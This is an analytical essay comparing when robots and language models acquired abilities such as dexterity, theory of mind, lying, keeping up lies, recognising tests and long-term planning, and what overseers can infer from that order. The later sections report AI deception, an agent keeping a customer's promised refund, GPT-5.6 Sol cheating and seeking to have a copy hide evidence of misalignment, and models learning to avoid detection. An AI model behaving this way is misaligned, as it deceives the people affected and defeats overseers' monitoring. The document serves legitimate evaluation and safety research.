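| Trial at a working site | Moving containers (Siemens) | Over 90% | 60 an hour |
| Paid use | Folding towels (DYNA Robotics) | 99% passed for quality | About 60% of a person's on napkins |
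| Paid use | Unloading boxes (Boston Dynamics) | Over 99% | Apparently faster than a person |

Success rates rise towards the bottom of the table mainly because the tasks become simpler and more uniform. The rise does not mean that robots improve once they leave the laboratory.

Homes are the hardest setting, and companies rarely report success, speed and human interventions together for a home new to the robot. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has shown a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, but it reports success rates and speeds for its laundry results in general rather than for that home. DYNA reports all three figures for its best-documented run, in which a robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, at 60% of human speed and without human help. However, the robot folded only napkins and was not working in an occupied home.

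A model running a household robot can do worse in a new home, at least in simulation. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's model Gemma controlled a simulated robot and connected appliances in ten new homes. It succeeded at 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task, but would have succeeded at 60.3% if the same tasks had been set in the home used for the main test. A scripted program completed all 174, so all of them were possible. In seven of the eight new homes where the situation came up, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it had never done in the main home. Gemma is much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, but its results are a good reason to distrust tests that use a single kitchen.

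The chance of failure also compounds over longer chores. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites two figures from Stanford's AI Index. By early 2026 the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time on short, tidy simulated tasks, but the best team completed only 12.4% of a set of realistic household activities. A chore of about 19 steps, each with an 89.4% chance of success, would be completed about 12% of the time. The number of steps could therefore explain the gap, even if no single step were harder than the short tasks.

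### Why handling is still behind

Robots may lag behind humans at physical work because evolution tuned human hands and brains for it, as Moravec and Erdil argue. Robots may instead lack data, or good hands and touch sensors. Their users may demand more reliability than chatbot users do, or investment in robotics may have come late. We can distinguish these explanations by asking what would happen if the amount of robot data grew a hundredfold and nothing else changed.

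| Explanation | Effect of a hundredfold increase in robot data |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary tuning | Some progress, but robots still need far more practice than people for each new skill |
| Scarce data | Large gains on today's robots, especially with unfamiliar objects and homes |
| Poor hands and touch | Gains where a camera shows enough, little change where the work depends on feel |
| Demand for reliability | Much better test scores, but a smaller change in what companies put to use |
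| Late investment | Gains only if data was what the money was needed for; otherwise progress follows spending |

The case that training data improves robots' physical skills is fairly strong. Physical Intelligence took a model already trained on robot data and trained it further on everyday tasks, such as using a key, with under nine hours of new data for most tasks. Its robots succeeded 52% of the time. When the company started from an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, the success rate was zero. According to Rivière and Denain, a model trained to tidy on data from about 104 homes did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in the new homes themselves. This suggests that varied data can solve much of the problem of unfamiliar rooms. Neither result shows how much another hundredfold increase in data would help.

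机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra controls robot arms without special training on robots. In one experiment, it copied a new task on its first attempt after receiving a video of a person doing it. Playground found that general models' robot scores closely follow their coding scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. If general ability carries over this well, robots may need less robot-specific data than the scarcity explanation implies.

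But the newest models are better at robotics than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend on Playground's index, which corresponds to about nine times the expected odds of beating a rival. Playground suspects, but can't confirm from public results, that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. That would support the data explanation after all.

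The strong form of the evolutionary explanation is hard to reconcile with the same evidence. If the brain's advantage were a much better way of learning to move, a model that learned mostly from text and pictures should not be able to copy a task from one video. But one success on one task is weak evidence, and the puzzle piece shows that the model is still far from human dexterity. Zador's version is harder to test this way because it makes much the same predictions as the scarce-data explanation.

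Hardware matters for some tasks. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who devised the challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that touch sensors are far behind cameras and are more expensive and delicate. Some companies instead put a camera on the wrist so that the model can estimate force from how the rubber on the fingers bends, though this works less well inside a pocket.

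Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because people recorded RT-2's training demonstrations by operating the robots remotely, so the robot's body was good enough for each of those tasks when a person controlled it. DeepMind's results from July 2026 also suggest that control is part of the problem. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It used the same five-fingered hand for both, as eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* points out, but screwing a bulb in requires keeping it aligned while turning it. A simple two-fingered gripper succeeded 89.6% of the time on precise insertion, while the five-fingered hand closed a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but for now a more human hand seems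 harder to control rather than more capable.

Time pressure is another obstacle, and more data would not remove it. AI agents could spend days on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a robot has a fraction of a second to catch a slipping glass. When GPT-6 Astra tried to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, it was too slow, and the run lasted five seconds. Anthropic found that its language models completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks when they controlled a robot arm at a low level, and did better when they could use a smaller model trained for movement. Roboticists disagree about whether that division of labour will last. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might do both the reasoning and the movement, while Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought such models were too slow and reacted too poorly to sudden changes. This obstacle fits Moravec's measure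 of difficulty, the amount of computing a task needs, better than it fits an explanation based on how old a skill is.

The effects of investment and data are hard to separate. According to 机器之心, OpenAI once closed its robotics team because robot data was so expensive, so the shortage of data was partly responsible for the lack of investment. Lee dates the present boom to RT-2 in 2023. The investment explanation predicts the fast progress seen three years later, but we would also expect that progress if general models had simply become good enough to help.

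The demand for reliability explains why robots are rare in homes better than it explains why they drop things in laboratories. If failures fall with the square root of the amount of data, which is a guess, a hundredfold increase in data would cut them tenfold, and a robot that now fails at 30% of chores would fail at 3%. At 20 chores a day, it would still fail about four times a week. Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists put the success rate of warehouse robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. Under the same assumption, raising the household robot's success rate from 97% to 99.9% would require a further 900-fold increase in data.

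## When deception and long-horizon planning have appeared

Moravec placed social interaction, along with hand-eye coordination, among the abilities hardest for machines, whereas around 1970 the robot Shakey could already plan. This suggests that machines should learn to plan long before they learn to deceive. Language models acquired these abilities in roughly the opposite order. In 2023 GPT-4 could pick the lie that would mislead a burglar, but no model beat the median person at a long, unfamiliar board game until September 2026.

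Deception takes several skills. A liar has to work out what the listener believes, say something false that will change that belief, notice when someone is checking, and stick to the story afterwards. Children acquire these skills years apart, so one can ask whether AI acquired them in the same order. That question is about ability, which is separate from propensity, or how often a system deceives unprompted, because a model could pass every test of lying without ever lying to a user.

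### Working out what someone else believes

In the best-known test of this skill, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, the child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. Most children can do this at around four, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Children’s Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition*. Questions about what one person thinks another thinks are harder, and children usually pass them at about six, according to *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind*, though *Desires and beliefs* gives seven for one classic story. The ages depend a lot on the version of the test. In *False belief understanding and “cool” inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children*, which used a packet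 of sweets, only 38% of four-year-olds were right about another person's belief.

Language models reached a similar level in 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave them 40 false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed that slight changes to such tasks could make an earlier model fail. When a story described a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the model correctly expected someone who had only read the label to think the bag held chocolate. But it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the person could see the popcorn.

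That weakness in judging what other people can see lasted longer than the trouble with beliefs. *CogToM*, the theory-of-mind test on which models' scores mostly followed expert agreement, has 8,513 questions of 46 types and covers 22 models dating from July 2023 to late 2025. In the low-scoring cluster that broke this pattern, experts agreed on every question but models averaged under 30%. Questions about another person's perception had the lowest scores, with a median of about 20%, below the 25% that guessing among four options would give. A score below chance suggests that models tended to choose a particular wrong answer, perhaps the view from the wrong side of the room.

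The benchmark also puts some of its tasks in the order in which children master them, from infancy to about age six. On six of these, from earliest to latest, Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. The rank correlation between human and machine difficulty is −0.94, almost a complete inversion. GPT-5.1 still showed a trace of this inversion in late 2025. It scored 96% on stories about hidden emotions but 62% on the See-Know Task, which asks whether someone knows something, given whether they have seen it.

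This is limited evidence. Qwen-7B-Chat is an extreme example, and all the models had to answer with a single letter, with no written reasoning. Most of the question types in the low-scoring cluster are also new ones the researchers added. More importantly, the ages come from different tests than the ones the models took. In the original version of the easiest task, a toddler watches an adult grimace at one food and smile at another, then hands over the food the adult liked. The models read a story about this and choose among four written answers, which toddlers can't do. The age at which children pass the original test therefore doesn't measure how hard the written version is for people.

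Tracking what others believe, at least, is no longer difficult for language models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 4,500 Sally-Anne questions that require several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 59% right when answering immediately, and GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, got 99% under the same condition.

### Saying something false on purpose

To study early lies, researchers tell a child not to peek at a hidden toy, turn away, and later ask whether the child peeked. Among children who peek, 20% to 30% of two-year-olds, 50% to 60% of four-year-olds and more than 80% of children over five deny it, according to results reviewed in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022).

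The earliest denials may not be real lies. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested 252 children aged two and a half. About a third peeked, and 27% of them denied it, but 40% of the children who had not peeked said they had. Children who falsely confess this often are probably not choosing their answers to influence the listener.

In a stricter test, the child must mislead a rival. The child sees someone hide a reward in one of two containers, and then a robber, who will keep whatever he finds, asks where it is. Three-year-olds typically fail to misinform him, but four-year-olds do it easily, so deliberate deception appears at about the same age as success on false-belief tests.

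In a 2024 study, Thilo Hagendorff gave language models much the same problem. In one scenario, a would-be burglar asks which room contains an expensive object, and the model chooses which room to recommend. GPT-4 chose the misleading answer about 99% of the time in simple scenarios like this. In harder scenarios, where the other person expected a lie and only the truth would mislead them, GPT-4 succeeded 71% of the time if it reasoned in writing first. These results are good evidence that GPT-4 can deceive, but weak evidence that it tends to, because most people would also lie to a burglar.

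A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, and language models often say false things by mistake. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, separates lies from mistakes.

1. It asks the model a factual question in a neutral setting, to find out what the model treats as true.
2. It asks about the same fact in a setting that creates pressure to lie, for example by having the model work as a company's publicist.
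3. If the second answer contradicts the first, it counts as a lie. If the first answer contradicts the facts, it counts as a mistake.

MASK counts a model as mistaken but honest if it wrongly believes a product is safe and says so both with and without pressure to lie. Several leading models of early 2025 lied in roughly half of the cases. Larger models made fewer mistakes but were no more honest. MASK therefore measures something closer to a propensity to lie, though only under pressure that its designers chose.

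The peeking experiments also mix skill and willingness. A five-year-old may deny peeking more often than a two-year-old because she is better at lying or because she is more willing to lie. A study of older children, cited in *Truthful but Misleading*, separates the two better. Children aged 11 to 16 lied less often than those aged eight to ten, but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they kept up a lie. So lying can become rarer without any loss of skill, and a fall in a model's rate of lying would not show that the model had become worse at lying.

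People need little skill to get away with a single lie, judging by how poorly others detect lies. A well-known 2006 review put adults' accuracy at telling lies from truths at 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Children's lies are about as hard to spot, according to *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection*. Lying becomes difficult when the liar has to answer later questions.

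### Keeping the story straight

After a child denies peeking at a toy, the researcher may ask what the toy is. A child who names it reveals the lie. Psychologists call this semantic leakage, and avoiding it requires working out what a child who hadn't peeked would know. Children usually become good at avoiding it from about age seven.

Maintaining a lie is at least partly a different skill from telling one. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which children's self-control and related abilities were more closely linked to maintaining a lie than to telling one. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, primary school children with a better understanding of planning were better at keeping their later answers consistent with their denials.

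The clearest early evidence for AI is from December 2024, when Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that once OpenAI's o1 had deceived someone in a test scenario, it maintained the deception in over 85% of its answers to follow-up questions. One confession is enough to end a lie, so if each answer independently had an 85% chance of preserving the story, the story would survive five questions 44% of the time and ten questions 20% of the time. These figures are probably too low, because a model that has denied something twice may well deny it again. Nobody seems to have put adults through the same interrogation, so it is unclear whether o1 was better or worse than a person at keeping up a lie.

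### Recognizing a test

People begin to recognize tests very early. *Two-year-old children differentiate test questions from genuine questions* (Grosse and Tomasello, 2012) found that two-year-olds respond differently to the same question depending on whether the adult seems to need the answer.

In March 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find a sentence buried in a long document, remarked that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test. Systematic measurements followed in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from ordinary use.

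AUROC is the usual measure of how well a model tells tests from ordinary use. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model scored 0.83, and a small group of people scored 0.92.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records. For each record, a model answered up to five yes-or-no questions, chosen from a list of 20 to suit that model. Its score for the record was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did best in its family. Part of Anthropic's gain may come from size, since Haiku is its smallest model. The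 study had no human comparison, and its 0.89 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.92 because the records were different.

The scores also depend on details that have little to do with recognizing a test. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use. In some cases, the choice of question mattered even more. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of some programming and office tasks as tests when asked about the motive for them, but more than 89% of the same tasks when asked where they came from. Both answers are defensible because a benchmark can consist of real work.

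An AUROC of 0.89 would also be less useful to a model than it sounds if tests are rare. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, a flagged conversation has only a 0.4% chance of being one. The researchers' sample can't show how often a model would be right in daily use, because more than half the records were tests.

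There is some evidence that models also do this without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of test runs with such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models without written reasoning made them less than 1% of the time, but the absence of a remark is weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using only the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models examined. This result does not establish whether the models act on that distinction.

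### How much models can work out without writing

People usually plan a lie without taking notes. Language models have relied much more on writing. They improved greatly at hard problems when developers trained them to write out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). A model's "no-CoT" time horizon is its 50% time horizon when it has to answer immediately.

*Think Fast* (2026) put GPT-5.5's time horizon without chain of thought at three minutes. Its median forecast was that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September, puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would be years ahead of that forecast. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based on mathematics alone, is 30 minutes.

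The follow-up's estimate depends on invented data. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few failures to show where the curve crosses 50%. The unadjusted fit to 31 benchmarks with short answers gave two and a half hours, with a huge margin of error. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people from two to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would fail every task. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which the model's scores hardly varied, and added no imaginary ones, the estimate was nine minutes.

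A commenter objected that the data don't justify the assumed failures. The researchers replied that the model already fails at much shorter puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do a day's work in its head. Their reply is reasonable, but it means the 19-minute figure partly reflects what they expected to find. Their test also used a new prompt that helped GPT-6 Astra answer immediately, so some of its lead over GPT-5.5 may come from the prompt.

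Accuracy clearly improved, from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 36% to 85% on open-ended questions about strategic scheming. But the ability is uneven and not very reliable. The model solved only 31% of Sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which combine Sudoku's rules with arithmetic. Its 80% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 80% of the time, was between one and two minutes.

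Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised accuracy on competition mathematics by another 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, which suggests that the gains come from extra computation. A language model does some computing for every word or number it reads, so a longer question lets it do more before it has to answer. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor.

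### Carrying out a plan and changing it

METR's software tasks test whether an agent can finish a long task when someone else has set the goal and a program checks whether the agent has reached it. Deciding what to do over a long period also requires an agent to choose intermediate goals, find out which are worthwhile, and abandon the bad ones. Games and simulated businesses come closest to testing this.

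*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure in which the player explores a ruined underground empire and brings treasure back to a trophy case. Over 40 runs of up to 500 moves, the models averaged less than 10% of the 350 possible points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75. Detailed instructions from the game's manual made no difference.

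In one run, Claude was carrying too much to climb a chimney, so it dropped a painting and a bag. It then reached the trophy case but had no treasure left to put in it, and went back down through a trap door it had already seen slam shut behind it. Each move made sense for reaching the next room, but Claude had given up the treasure it was supposed to bring home. ChatGPT failed differently, repeatedly returning to a mailbox it had already emptied.

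Gerrits suggests that larger models may not fix these failures, because the failures may reflect a difference in kind between models and people. The study can't establish that, since it had no human players. *Zork* is a hard game, and reaching 10% in 500 moves may be normal for a beginner. The models tested are also a year old.

Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, compares models with only one person. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 and the person with $844. But a good average can hide an inability to recover from one wrong belief. Every model had some runs that collapsed. For example, an agent might assume that a delivery had arrived, fail to find it, and never get back to selling drinks.

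A second version lasts a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on it in February 2026, a record at the time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. In one run the model promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the run doesn't show how often it would cheat customers without that instruction.

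The best evidence on learning and changing strategy comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. Agents play the first five days of the game's campaign ten times, and only the last two attempts count, so they can use the first eight to experiment. Each attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours. The player has to discover the 21 objectives.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that the best models did not improve even over 30 attempts and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. They played carelessly from turn to turn. Losing cards from the deck, which the game calls fatigue, brings the day to an end. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play.

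The models also hardly experimented. Players build a deck before each attempt, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. A player who tries eight of the 32 broad deck types at random has a 93% chance of trying at least one from the best quarter, compared with 25% for a player who sticks to one type. Every model used one type for at least half of its practice attempts, and some never tried another. Newer models were no better at this, and Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1.

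Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how quickly this changed. Over the summer, Epoch paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. In September, GPT-6 Astra's average score was above these players' median, and frontier models occasionally matched the best of them. In October, Epoch reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card.

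Epoch has since banned that card because it lets a player skip much of the planning that the benchmark is meant to measure. The ban seems fair, but the best human player had also used it, and earlier models had played it without working out how powerful it was. Finding such a shortcut is also a strategic skill, even if the shortcut makes the game a poorer test of other strategic skills.

Models now also learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. Outside auditors had found that agents let their notes fill with irrelevant anecdotes and did not correct contradictions. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes.

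ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, shows a similar change. According to R&D World, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize says the model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had made up. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes took a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost sight of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra handles such messages better. This is the company's own account, but the failure it describes closely matches what went wrong in *Zork*.

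None of these games lasts for weeks or has goals as vague as those of a real business. Results also depend heavily on the difficulty setting. Epoch AI reports that the models that have nearly mastered *Slay the Spire* at its easiest setting win at most 20% of games at the hardest.

### The order so far

| Skill | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what someone knows from what they have seen | Before they pass false-belief tests | 62% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025 |
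| Predicting a false belief | About age 4 | 75% for GPT-4 in 2023; 99% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, without written reasoning |
| Choosing a lie that misleads | About age 4 | About 99% for GPT-4 in 2023, in simple scenarios |
| Keeping to a false story | From about age 7 | Over 85% of follow-up answers for o1 in December 2024 |
| Recognizing a test | Signs of it at age 2; AUROC of 0.92 in a later, harder test | AUROC of 0.83 in 2025; 0.89 in 2026 on different records |
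| Reasoning without writing | Horizon measured in human time | 3 minutes for GPT-5.5; probably 15 to 40 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
| Running a simulated vending machine | $844 for one person | About $2,200 on average in February 2025, with some collapses |
| Learning an unfamiliar board game | 20 to 40 hours of play | No learning in July 2026; above the median person in September |

Most of these abilities appeared in models in the same order as in people. Models could predict false beliefs before anyone showed that they could keep up a lie, and they mastered a difficult board game last. The exception is judging what someone knows from what they have seen. Small children can do this, but GPT-5.1 often failed at it two years after GPT-4 had passed tests that children find harder.

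The rank correlation between the human and machine orders depends on the See-Know Task. Without it, the correlation across false beliefs, keeping to a story and the board game is 1. Adding it as the easiest skill for people lowers the correlation to 0.4 if models mastered it between late 2025 and September 2026, or to −0.2 if they mastered it later or still haven't. Four skills are far too few to establish a correlation, and the dates show when someone ran a test, which may be long after a model could have passed it. The machine order therefore neither clearly matches the human order nor clearly reverses it.

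The order in which these abilities appeared counts against Moravec's division between reasoning and social skill. Shakey's kind of planning, with a fixed goal and a complete list of actions, came early, but models could tell a useful lie before they could choose and revise goals. Training data may explain this order better than evolution does. Novels, plays and court reports contain many examples of people deceiving each other, often with an account of what each person believed. Far fewer texts record how a player worked out a strategy for an obscure game, or state what someone across a table can see.

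## What overseers can infer from the order

Companies, evaluators and regulators have to decide how closely to supervise an AI system before they know everything it can do, so they infer abilities they haven't seen from those they have. Some conclude that a model that fails at simple things is harmless, and others that deception will emerge early because people find it hard. Evaluators treat the length of the tasks a model can complete as a warning sign of dangerous autonomy. A harmful plan that requires several abilities may not be possible until the model has acquired the last of them. Each of these inferences depends on an assumption about how a model's abilities are related.

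### Simple failures as reassurance

Overseers who watch a language model lose a game that a child could win can't infer that it is unable to do anything dangerous. That inference would assume that dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, are harder than the game, and that a system which fails an easy task will also fail harder ones. The second assumption is roughly true of people within one subject, but it is false of language models. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 answered nearly every question in a German medical exam correctly but scored under 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In a late 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR noted that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

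*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes such ability as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, which users find hard to locate because a small change in wording or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one. One failure may therefore be poor evidence even about the simple skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. A child may fail a false-belief test because she misunderstands the question, and a model may fail one because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a high probability.

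Failure at a simple task is still informative about a dangerous one if both need the same skill. METR was concerned about "rogue replication", in which an AI gets money and computers, keeps them, and runs without human control while fraud investigators and police look for it. An agent that can't keep a vending machine stocked probably can't replicate this way, because both tasks require it to keep track of resources and notice when something has gone wrong. The same failure is very weak evidence about whether the agent can find security flaws in software.

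Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and that 60% of models that can't do it would fail a certain simple test. If half of the models that can do the task would also fail the test, a failure lowers the overseer's estimate only from 20% to 17%. If the dangerous task depends on the tested skill, perhaps only 5% of the models that can do the task would fail the test, because of formatting or bad luck. A failure then lowers the estimate to 2%.

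### Difficulty as a reason for alarm

The inverse relation raises the opposite worry about deception. If machines learn first what people find hard, and skilled deception is hard for people, then machines should learn it early. Evidence from written tests and timed tasks already counts against the idea that machines learn first what people find hard, at least as a general rule. Whether skilled deception is hard for people depends on the kind of deception and on how one measures difficulty.

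People find it easy to tell a single lie but hard to keep up a deception for months. If the inverse relation held for deception, machines would master the long deception before the single lie. That is nearly impossible, because a long deception is made up of single lies. The same problem arises for any task that contains a simpler one, which is a reason to doubt that the inverse relation could ever hold within one kind of skill.

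Erdil's theory can support predicting either early or late automation of deception. The best con artists are far more skilled than the median liar, which by his measure suggests early automation. But animals deceived each other long before people existed, so natural selection has had a long time to improve the skill, which suggests late automation.

The alarm was justified because Hagendorff's tests showed that GPT-4 could choose a misleading lie in 2023. The argument from difficulty did not justify it, since it would have given the same answer whatever those tests had found. Overseers also can't use that argument to infer whether a model that keeps up a lie through ten questions could keep one up through months of monitored work.

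Tests of ability also don't show how often a model deceives people in practice, and this is hard to infer from the number of cases its monitors catch. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The incidents that OpenAI itself reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

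Suppose a model deceives people in 4% of its tasks and monitors catch half of those cases, so they see deception in 2% of tasks. They see deception in only 0.5% of its successor's tasks. The new model may deceive people in 1% of tasks, with monitors still catching half the cases, or it may deceive them as often as before, with monitors now catching one case in eight. According to METR, outsiders running an ordinary test before release can't tell which is true, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

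### Task length as a warning

In 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that ties dangerous AI abilities to required precautions. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some safety judgments made under these frameworks have relied on how long tasks take people.

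One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Since that is difficult to test, Anthropic chose an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. It would treat a model below the checkpoint as safely below the threshold. When a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed by then to have stronger protection against theft of the model, or be close to having it.

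METR used its time horizon to put a ceiling on risk over the following six months.

1. It measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.
2. It projected many plausible growth rates forward from many plausible starting points, allowing for the chance that OpenAI had equally capable models in-house before release.
3. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other reasonable methods gave less than 20 hours.
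4. It judged that even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication or for making AI researchers more than ten times as fast.

METR made the last judgment because a tenfold speed-up leaves people with a tenth of the time they used to spend. Reviewing and correcting an AI's code probably takes longer than that in at least some areas, so the AI would have to work with almost no supervision.

A 50% horizon is a weak upper limit on what an agent can do if the agent can try repeatedly. With a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes and METR's usual slope, an agent would complete a 100-hour task about 15% of the time. Ten independent attempts would give it an 80% chance of at least one success. In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way, so the real chance would be lower. METR also expects agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests. The limit is therefore more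 convincing for a plan in which one failure alerts the police than for one in which an agent can fail unnoticed.

By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and was probably past Anthropic's checkpoint. In February Anthropic (2026) decided the model had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

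Claude Mythos Preview then beat the best human results on every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the company's report on the model. It also completed two of three tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't replace the company's researchers, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. One of 18 employees surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. It was worse than senior researchers at skills that included managing week-long tasks by itself and checking its own work. So a model can complete tasks that take people a week and still lack abilities that the threshold was meant to capture.

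The measure was even less useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

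METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines the threshold for automated AI research without using task hours. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress is running at twice its previous pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. These conditions are much closer to what people fear than an eight-hour programming task is, but they probably give less warning. Anthropic suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

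### The last missing part

Suppose a harmful plan has four steps, and a model would succeed at them 95%, 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.15

Making the model perfect at the first three steps would raise the plan's chance of success only to 0.20. Raising the model's success rate on the last step from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the plan's chance of success to 0.62. When the plan becomes likely to work therefore depends almost entirely on when the model acquires the last skill it needs.

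Correlated failures would change the result. If the model manages the last step only in runs where the other three go well, the plan succeeds 20% of the time. If it manages the last step only in runs where another step fails, the plan never succeeds. Once the last step's success rate reaches 80%, the plan's success rate can range from 55% to 80%. *Section 2* describes a real case of conflicting steps. Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that would assemble correctly, or sequences that would evade safety screening, but it could not reliably design sequences that did both, so multiplying its separate success rates would have overstated the danger.

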